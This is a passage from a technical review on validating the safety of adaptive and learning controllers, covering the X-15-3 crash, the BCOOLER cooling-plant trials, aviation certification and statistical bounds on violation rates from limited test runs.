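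#### What the adaptive loop contributed

Several causes were unrelated to adaptation. Managers had not required environmental tests of the probe before its installation. The main attitude display had two modes, and after Adams took manual control, his inputs fit the mode that was not selected. On the ground, the telemetry became erratic a minute into the flight and one controller noticed unusual servo movements, but the flight controller kept telling Adams that he looked "real good". Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it.

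The adaptive loop may have added to the trouble before the spin. The X-15-3 engaged its steering rockets based on the gain, which electrical noise lowers. Barshi and colleagues say the rockets worked only intermittently during the wing-rocking manoeuvre, and noise lowering the gain is a likely reason.

The controller's role in the last 17 seconds is much clearer. The electrical disturbance had ended 44 seconds before the surfaces began to oscillate, so noise was no longer driving the gain. The aircraft was falling into denser air, where a gain suited to thin air is far too high, and the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. According to NASA's 1971 account, the aircraft lost damping and effective control, so its violent motions continued until the forces on it exceeded its strength. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to loads from the oscillating surfaces.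 Either way, the controller eliminated the pilot's last chance of recovery, although he might not have been able to pull out of an inverted dive at nearly five times the speed of sound.

Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control, and Barshi and colleagues think he forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. The system monitored for some component failures, but a gain can be dangerously high even when every component is working as designed. In effect, the switch to a simpler controller depended on a pilot whose workload was extremely high.

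The accident record can't show whether adaptive control made the X-15 more dangerous overall. The adaptive aircraft made 65 of the 199 flights and had the programme's only fatal accident, while the two fixed-gain aircraft made the other 134 flights. But if all the flights had been equally risky, a single fatal accident would still have had about a one-in-three chance of happening on an adaptive flight. Pilots rated the adaptive aircraft about as highly as the others in most phases of flight, and higher during re-entry. The case for blaming the adaptive loop therefore rests on how the loop works and on the recorded oscillation rather than on accident rates.

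#### A comparison run in simulation

Dydek and colleagues tried to supply the missing comparison by simulating the aircraft with their reconstruction of the MH-96, and then with a newer adaptive controller that has a stability proof. In both simulations, the right-hand surface for pitch and roll lost 80 per cent of its effect after 80 seconds. With the MH-96, the heading drifted, paused near 15 degrees and drifted again, and the aircraft went into a rolling dive. The aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre with the newer controller.

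The newer design starts from gains calculated for different flight conditions and adds adaptive corrections. Before adapting, it subtracts the part of the tracking error caused by a control surface reaching its limit, because otherwise it might keep commanding more deflection from a surface that can't move any further. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) again present a controller of this kind in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*.

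The simulation shows that a plausible fault could produce much of what happened, but Dydek and colleagues assumed that fault. They had no flight data from the crash and worked from the radio transcript. Unlike the real aircraft, their simulated one neither overdid the wing-rocking manoeuvre nor recovered from the spin. They also replaced the pilot with a simple automatic controller, so the simulation could not capture the effect of a misread display. By contrast, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) used reconstructed flight data and found that electrical and instrument failures substantially affected the pilot's decisions.

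The model that Dydek and colleagues describe limits how far a control surface can move, but the roll failures in NASA's record came from the limit on how fast it could move. A proof that covers a limit on position does not automatically cover a limit on speed. Their claim that modern controllers would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely goes well beyond what a test with one assumed fault can show.

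### Cooling plants with daily retraining

The X-15-3's controller adjusted a few gains by a fixed rule. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller, BCOOLER, that learned across episodes, and its policy changed every day. BCOOLER ran the plants that chill water for air conditioning at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

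BCOOLER chose new settings every five minutes. It generated up to 100,000 candidates that satisfied 59 limits on its actions, such as the permitted range for a chiller's temperature setting. Ten neural networks then predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on 24 measured quantities that had limits. BCOOLER rejected a candidate if the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded a limit. For example, if the water temperature limit was 45°F, it would reject a candidate with a predicted temperature of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F. It usually took the remaining candidate with the best energy score, but 5 per cent of the time it explored a less certain one.

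The action limits were hard constraints because BCOOLER could check them before acting. The limits on measured quantities held only if the predictions were right, and the building managers tolerated small violations.

The plant's own management system checked each action BCOOLER chose and could modify it. Control returned to the old rule-based controller if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no acceptable action. Engineers could also switch BCOOLER off by hand. Staff of Trane, which supplied the management system, then had to turn BCOOLER back on.

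Unlike most operating records, this test allowed a comparison with the old controller. BCOOLER and the old controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It stayed within the limits most of the time and violated them "at a comparable rate" to the old controller.

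This is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the updates. Daily retraining over three months produces about 90 policies, but Luo and colleagues chart each limit's violations as an average over a whole trial, which could hide a week of frequent violations after one update. They also relaxed some limits during the project because both controllers were breaking them, so a fall in violations might not mean that the policy had improved. Their analysis leaves out the two hours after each handover, when a problem with switching would be most likely to appear. They do not say how often the fallbacks took over.

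Recalibrating a sensor could cause BCOOLER to violate a temperature limit. In one case, a chiller's own temperature sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER successfully learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the pipe. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same policy would send 47°F water into the pipe, and the violation might last until new data corrected the model. Luo and colleagues observed a sudden jump in readings after a recalibration but do not report a violation from it.

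#### Reports from 2025 and 2026

More recent accounts emphasise energy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026) still treats the two BCOOLER trials as its main case for commercial cooling, but describes them as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and others, in which a policy trained on existing logs saved 14 to 21 per cent of energy in a working data centre. Energy savings alone are weak evidence of safety, since a plant can save energy by letting temperatures rise.

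The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that one method led to far fewer temperature violations than training that only penalises them in the reward. The method first imitates an existing controller and then corrects unsafe actions before they reach the plant. As with any action filter, the reduction is attributable to the learned controller and the filter together.

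Some developers plan to stop training before deployment. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes training in simulation with safety guardrails, then testing with real hardware. The policy would next run in "shadow mode", computing actions from live data while the existing controller stays in charge. The final stage would use a lightweight version of the network built for running rather than training. This is a deployment plan, so there is no operating record yet.

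### Certification and frozen policies

Aviation rules for machine learning are still at the proposal stage in Europe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

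A scope that covers supervised and unsupervised learning does not settle whether a certified controller may learn during operation, because either kind of training can stop before approval or continue in service. A strong practical reason to freeze the policy is that test results apply only to the version engineers tested. A controller that retrains every night, as BCOOLER did, would start each day with a policy that no certifier had examined.

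A freezing rule would also need to define what must stay fixed. During the last flight, the MH-96's gains changed under a fixed adjustment rule and contributed to the loss of the aircraft. Freezing a neural network's weights would still allow a separate adaptive gain of this kind.

Where regulators require a frozen policy, its service record can reveal rare conditions and persistent violations, and can be used to estimate the policy's violation probability. It can't show whether further training would have removed a violation or introduced one. Approved software revisions would allow some comparisons, but they may be years apart and include many changes besides the further training.

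Engineers could collect more evidence by training a second copy of the controller in shadow mode while the frozen copy controls the plant. The second copy's log would show when an update first led it to choose an action outside a known limit. But the plant would respond only to the frozen copy's actions, so the log would contain none of the trajectories that the updated copy would have produced.

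## What a small number of safe trajectories can establish

Testers can rarely observe one version of a controller for long when it keeps learning. What a few safe runs can establish depends on how many there are, how the testers chose them, and whether the policy changed during testing. The simplest case is a frozen policy tested in independent runs, with initial states and disturbances drawn from the distribution the plant will meet in use.

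### The bound after a clean record

If the policy's violation probability is p, the chance that n independent runs all stay safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all safe | Upper bound on the violation probability | Test time at 15 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 15 seconds |
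| 3 | 63% | 45 seconds |
| 5 | 45% | 75 seconds |
| 20 | 14% | 5 minutes |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 75 minutes |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | 12.5 hours |

For more than about 20 runs, the bound is close to 3/n. A policy with 20 safe runs may never fail, so the bound is not an estimate of p. But a policy that fails in one run out of eight would also produce 20 safe runs about 7 per cent of the time, so the test can't rule out that failure rate at this confidence level.

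The times in the table exclude resets and repairs. Walking for 12.5 hours wears a robot's joints, so the plant may have changed by the end of the test.

A violation raises the upper bound on the failure rate. CogRun completed 19 of its 20 forest trips, and for a frozen policy one failure in 20 gives an upper bound of 22 per cent.

A few runs can still be enough to compare two controllers. On the same path, the robot lost its balance on 7 of 20 trips with Real-DRL and on none with CogRun. If falls were equally likely with either controller and the trips were independent, all seven would occur with Real-DRL only 0.4 per cent of the time. The trips were not fully independent, because both policies were learning and an early fall could affect later trips. Even so, the results support the claim that the robot falls less often with CogRun more strongly than the claim that it rarely falls with CogRun.

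### Road deaths and the scale of testing

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars, with a mile in place of a run. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

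Those 275 million miles are the best case. If the cars' true fatality rate equals that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. If the cars are really 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it takes 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same fleet, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that they are safer. If they are only 5 per cent safer, it takes 215 billion miles.

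More common events require fewer test miles. Drivers reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate a matching rate. A robot's testers could similarly count small margins instead of violations, but this helps only if small margins predict violations.

The robotaxi company Waymo has driven almost the distance required in the best case, with no deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, but that this is too few to analyse fatal crashes separately. A regional news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo car and another vehicle then hit him. If the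 count includes deaths regardless of fault, a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo argues that statistical significance depends on the number of events and the size of the difference, so a large improvement can be detected early. The argument is correct for the outcomes Waymo can count. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about 3 crashes against an expected 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, although the expected number depends on how the company models human drivers.

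An overall rate can hide differences between places or conditions. Clubic also describes an independent study by the American car insurers' research institute, which found 68 per cent fewer crashes overall but 4 per cent more in Austin, though the Austin increase may be due to chance. Reporting a controller's violations separately for each floor, load and command could show similar differences.

### Steps, starts and seeds

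Counting the steps of a run as separate trials does not tighten the bound on the chance that a run fails. A 50-second cart-pole run has 1,500 steps, and entering n = 1,500 in the formula gives a bound of 0.2 per cent on the chance of a violation at each step. But a run fails if any of its steps fails, and at 0.2 per cent per step, 1,500 independent steps contain at least one violation 95 per cent of the time. The table gives the same bound for a single run.

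The steps are not independent either. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) models a plant with unknown parameters, such as the mass of a payload, that vary between episodes but stay fixed during each one. Suppose one payload in five is heavy enough to topple a robot. A run with a light payload then supplies 1,500 safe steps, none of which shows what would happen with a heavy one. Lew and colleagues criticise an earlier method for treating such a fixed unknown as fresh random variation at every step, which ignores the correlation between steps.

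Lew and colleagues also distinguish between limiting the risk at each step and limiting the risk over a whole trajectory. If each of 1,500 steps has a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe and the steps are independent, a run has a 78 per cent chance of containing a violation. That chance could be as low as 0.1 per cent if the violations were all concentrated in one run in a thousand that was unsafe at every step. Lew and colleagues therefore set a single limit on the probability of violating any constraint at any time.

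Starting states, random seeds and episodes each answer a different question:

- Several starts show whether one policy can handle different situations.
- Several seeds repeat the training with different random choices, which shows whether the algorithm reliably produces safe policies.
- Successive episodes show how one policy changes as it learns.

Testing each policy more times does not make up for having few training runs. Suppose researchers train with five seeds, a common number in the benchmarks, and test each final policy from 100 random starts. If all 500 tests are safe, that is good evidence about those five policies. But the researchers have trained only five times, so as many as 45 per cent of training runs might still produce an unsafe policy.

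The formula also assumes that the starting states are chosen at random. Cao and colleagues ran all four saved copies of the cart-pole policy from the same three starting states, so the 12 runs cover only three situations. Testers can make a test more demanding by deliberately choosing difficult starting states, but the results then give no simple bound.

### When every episode tests a different policy

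During continual learning, n episodes test n policies with violation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The chance of a clean record is

(1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)·…·(1 − pₙ).

For a given average probability, this product is largest when all the probabilities are equal. The same formula as before therefore bounds the average probability of a violation, which after 20 safe episodes is at most 14 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The policy from episode 20 has run only once, so the bound on its own probability of a violation is 95 per cent, and the policy for episode 21 has not run, so the record gives no bound for it.

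Suppose that the violation probability is zero for the first 14 episodes and 20 per cent from then on. The chance that episodes 15 to 20 are all safe is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. Someone who sees 20 clean episodes may conclude that the controller is reliable, even though it now fails in about one run in five. The average violation probability over the 20 episodes is 6 per cent, so the bound of 14 per cent is correct, but it describes policies that are no longer in use.

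Drawing conclusions about the next policy requires assuming a limit on how fast the probability of a violation can change. If each update could raise it by at most one percentage point, 20 episodes without a violation would give an upper bound of about 24 per cent for episode 21. Ordinary learning algorithms don't provide such a limit. CPO, for example, caps the average change in action probabilities, but small changes at each of 1,500 steps can add up to a very different trajectory.

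Pooling can also make a policy look worse than it is, because old violations stay in the record. Testing the current policy avoids this, but becomes harder as the policy gets better. Kalra and Paddock expect that verifying changes in performance will take many millions of miles as self-driving cars improve.

### Episodes that readers don't see

A paper often plots only a few episodes out of many. If v of n episodes contain a violation and the researchers choose k to plot at random, the chance that every plot looks safe is

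C(n − v, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes from n. With one bad episode in 20, four random plots miss it 80 per cent of the time. With two bad episodes, they miss both 63 per cent of the time.

Plotting episodes at regular intervals helps detect violations that persist across episodes. Cao and colleagues plot episodes 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 of their robot's training, so a violation in five consecutive episodes would appear in at least one plot, but one that lasted from episode 6 to episode 9 would not appear.

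These calculations assume that the choice of episodes did not depend on the results. If researchers pick the clearest or most typical plots after seeing them all, nobody can calculate the chance of a missed violation. A table with the smallest margin for each episode avoids the problem and takes up less space than four plots.

### What a proof changes

A defender of the SeC-Learning Machine could reply that its safety claim rests on a proof, which, if valid, covers every run that meets its assumptions, including runs that nobody has made. On this view, the plots illustrate the theorem, and 299 of them are not needed to establish it.

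This reply is mathematically sound, but a physical robot is guaranteed to be safe only if it meets the assumptions. Engineers can use its trajectories to test whether it does. Cao and colleagues assume a limit on how quickly the error in the backup's model changes from one state to another. The log of a run contains the predicted and actual next state at every step, so engineers can compute the model error and check whether it changes faster than the limit allows. This test is more sensitive than waiting for a violation, because the error can break the limit many times before the robot leaves the envelope.

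The bound for clean records then applies to the assumption that the model error stays within its limit. If the error stays within the limit in 20 random runs, we know only that the chance of it exceeding the limit in another such run is below 14 per cent. Physical reasoning may support a much lower figure, for example if the largest possible payload produces an error well within the limit.

One violation, by contrast, can refute the claim. If the plant leaves the envelope during a run that the theorem is supposed to cover, then an assumption is false, the software differs from the design, or the proof contains a mistake. Engineers may be able to fix the problem, but they can't dismiss it as one bad run in a thousand, because the theorem rules out any violation.

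Lew and colleagues base their safety guarantee partly on two assumptions about how well the model learned from earlier data, which testers can check empirically before deployment. They also need a starting region from which a simple controller is sure to keep the plant safe, and they say that computing such regions for general nonlinear systems is an active area of research. Their guarantee allows a small probability of failure over the whole task, so a single violation would be evidence against it but would not disprove it.

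### Getting more from limited tests

#### Retesting saved copies

The most direct remedy for a changing policy is to freeze a copy and test it many times. In simulation, 299 cart-pole runs of 50 seconds each take about four hours of simulated time and can be done in parallel. The previous copy can keep controlling the real plant until the new one passes.

Testing many copies increases the chance that at least one bound is wrong. If 20 copies are all just bad enough to fail, engineers testing each at 95 per cent confidence should expect to pass about one by mistake. To be 95 per cent sure that all 20 bounds hold, they can allow each bound a 0.25 per cent chance of error instead of 5 per cent. Showing that a copy's violation probability is below 1 per cent then takes 597 clean runs, about twice as many as at 95 per cent confidence.

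A small set of runs on the physical machine can test whether the simulator predicts the margins correctly, while more simulated runs do not narrow the Sim2Real gap.

#### Searching for failures

Random tests mostly run under conditions that the policy handles well. *Falsification* instead searches for a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines it as finding a disturbance trajectory x whose outcome f(x) breaks the specification. The tester can treat the system as a black box, choosing its inputs and observing its outputs without access to the policy's weights.

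For the two-variable cart with reduced braking, using the safety margin to choose starts can find a violation in fewer runs than random sampling. Starting half a metre from the centre, the cart breaks its limit if its outward speed is above 1.79 m/s. If starting speeds are uniform between 0 and 2 m/s, about 10 per cent of starts lead to a violation, and five random runs have a 57 per cent chance of finding none. But the margin falls as the starting speed rises, from 0.50 m at rest to 0.27 m at 1 m/s and −0.07 m at 2 m/s. A search that follows this trend to faster starts finds the violation on its third run.

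Real searches have many more inputs. According to *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020), researchers have used genetic algorithms, tree search and reinforcement learning, among other methods. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses falsification to find unsafe trajectories of ship systems and states that this gives no formal proof of correctness. A search that finds no unsafe trajectories also gives no simple bound on how often they occur in use, because its runs are not drawn at random from the conditions of use.

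The failure that a search finds may also be very unlikely. *Adaptive stress testing* therefore looks for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy that chooses the disturbances, and rewards that policy for causing a violation with disturbances that are probable under a stated model. Suppose kicks to a robot follow a normal distribution, and either one kick of four standard deviations or four kicks of one standard deviation would topple it. The four small kicks are about 400 times more likely than one large kick with no others, so they are more useful to find.

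The method needs a credible probability model for the disturbances. Like falsification, it tends to converge on a single failure and leave others unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out.

During continual learning, engineers can use a known failure as a regression test. Rerunning it after every update takes little compute and shows whether the violation persists or has come back. Passing is weaker evidence if the policy has since trained on the same example, because it may have learned to handle that exact case and still fail in a similar one. Finding new violations requires a new search for each version of the policy.

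#### Estimating rare failures

A tester may want to know both how a policy fails and how often. Plain random sampling needs many runs to estimate the failure rate when failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a probability to within 20 per cent takes about 96 failures, or roughly 96,000 runs if one run in a thousand fails.

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws each disturbance x from a distribution q that produces failures more often than the real distribution p, then gives each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x). The average weight over all runs, with safe runs counted as zero, estimates the true failure probability.

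Suppose gust strength follows a standard normal distribution and a gust above 3 causes a violation. The probability of a violation is 0.135 per cent, and estimating it to within 20 per cent by plain sampling takes about 71,000 runs. If the tester instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 3, half of the runs produce a violation. To correct for the shifted distribution, the tester gives a gust of exactly 3 a weight of about 0.011 and larger gusts smaller weights. About 325 runs then give the same precision.

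The estimate can be far too low if the new distribution almost never produces one kind of failure. Suppose that gusts below −2.5, which blow from the opposite direction, also cause a violation. The true probability is then 0.76 per cent, but a sample centred on 3 will almost never contain such a gust. The tester would report 0.135 per cent with apparently good precision, although the true figure is more than five times as high.

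Much of the research in this area is about choosing q well. The 2024 paper on state-dependent proposals lets the distribution of disturbances depend on the system's current state, so a push can become more likely just when the robot is off balance. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) builds a distribution over failures, which it also uses to find individual failures and the most likely one. Both treat the system as a black box, so a neural-network policy poses no special difficulty. But after an update, the old q may concentrate on failures that no longer occur and miss new ones.

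#### Scenario and conformal bounds

Engineers often use the same runs to adjust a design and to judge it. The *scenario approach* accounts for this. Suppose they make 299 random runs with a frozen policy, record the largest value of s′Ps in each, and set an alarm just above the highest of these values. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 1 per cent of future runs will trigger the alarm. This bound comes from the same formula as the one for clean records, because the engineers have adjusted only one number.

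For convex problems with d adjustable numbers and N random scenarios, the probability that the violation probability exceeds ε is at most

Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

With ε = 0.01 and two adjustable numbers, 95 per cent confidence requires 473 scenarios instead of 299. With a thousand adjustable numbers, it requires more than 100,000. A neural network has many thousands of weights and its training is not a convex problem, so this version of the theorem can't certify the network from its own training runs. It is more useful for a small design choice made after training. The alarm in the example must also leave the runs unchanged. If it switched on a backup, future runs would no longer follow the distribution the engineers sampled.

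*Conformal prediction* needs fewer runs but gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose engineers record the largest s′Ps in each of 99 runs of a frozen policy. If the next run comes from the same conditions, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the highest value, so the probability that the next run exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1 per cent. This bound holds on average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. Their particular set may be unrepresentative, so the bound for that set is 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

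The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the runs would be equally likely in any order. An update after run 99 breaks this, because the last run then comes from a different policy. Adaptive versions raise or lower the threshold according to recent misses and can control the long-run frequency of misses even as conditions change. Controlling that frequency is of little use for a plant that must not fail on the first run after an update.

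#### Stopping rules and repeated looks

The formula for clean records assumes the testers don't start again after a failure. To show a violation probability below 10 per cent, they need 29 clean runs. Suppose the true probability is exactly 10 per cent and they reset the count after each violation. They will eventually get 29 clean runs in a row, after about 200 runs on average, which takes less than an hour at 15 seconds per run.

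Continual learning makes it easy to justify the mistake of restarting the safety test after each violation, because each violation leads to an update and it seems reasonable to test the updated policy from scratch. But even if the updates change nothing important, the controller will eventually pass.

A *sequential test* stays valid however often the testers check the results. For the same 10 per cent limit, they can keep a score that starts at 1. Each safe run multiplies the score by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each violation multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. The average multiplier is exactly 1 if the true probability of a violation is 10 per cent, and below 1 if the probability is higher. In either case, the score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20.

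The policy passes when the score reaches 20, which takes 36 clean runs, or 55 safe runs and one violation. The extra runs are needed so that testing can continue after a violation. The 0.02 in the multipliers is a guess at the policy's true violation probability. A poor guess slows the test but doesn't invalidate it. The test requires each run to have the stated risk regardless of earlier results. If the policy changes during the test, a pass shows only that at least one of the policies had a violation probability below 10 per cent.

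The same problem affects public safety records. Waymo calculates its 95 per cent confidence intervals with standard methods for a single analysis but updates its figures repeatedly. A reader who waits for the first significant result has more than a 5 per cent chance of being misled. This hardly matters when the reduction in injury crashes is 82 per cent, but it could matter for a small improvement in one city.

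For a controller that changes between tests, engineers can divide the permitted error among the versions. They might allow 2.5 per cent for the first version, 1.25 per cent for the second, and half the previous share for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. To show a violation probability below 10 per cent, the first version then needs 36 runs without a violation, the second 42 and the third 49. A policy that updates after every episode gets only one run per version during training, so engineers have to get the required runs by testing saved copies.
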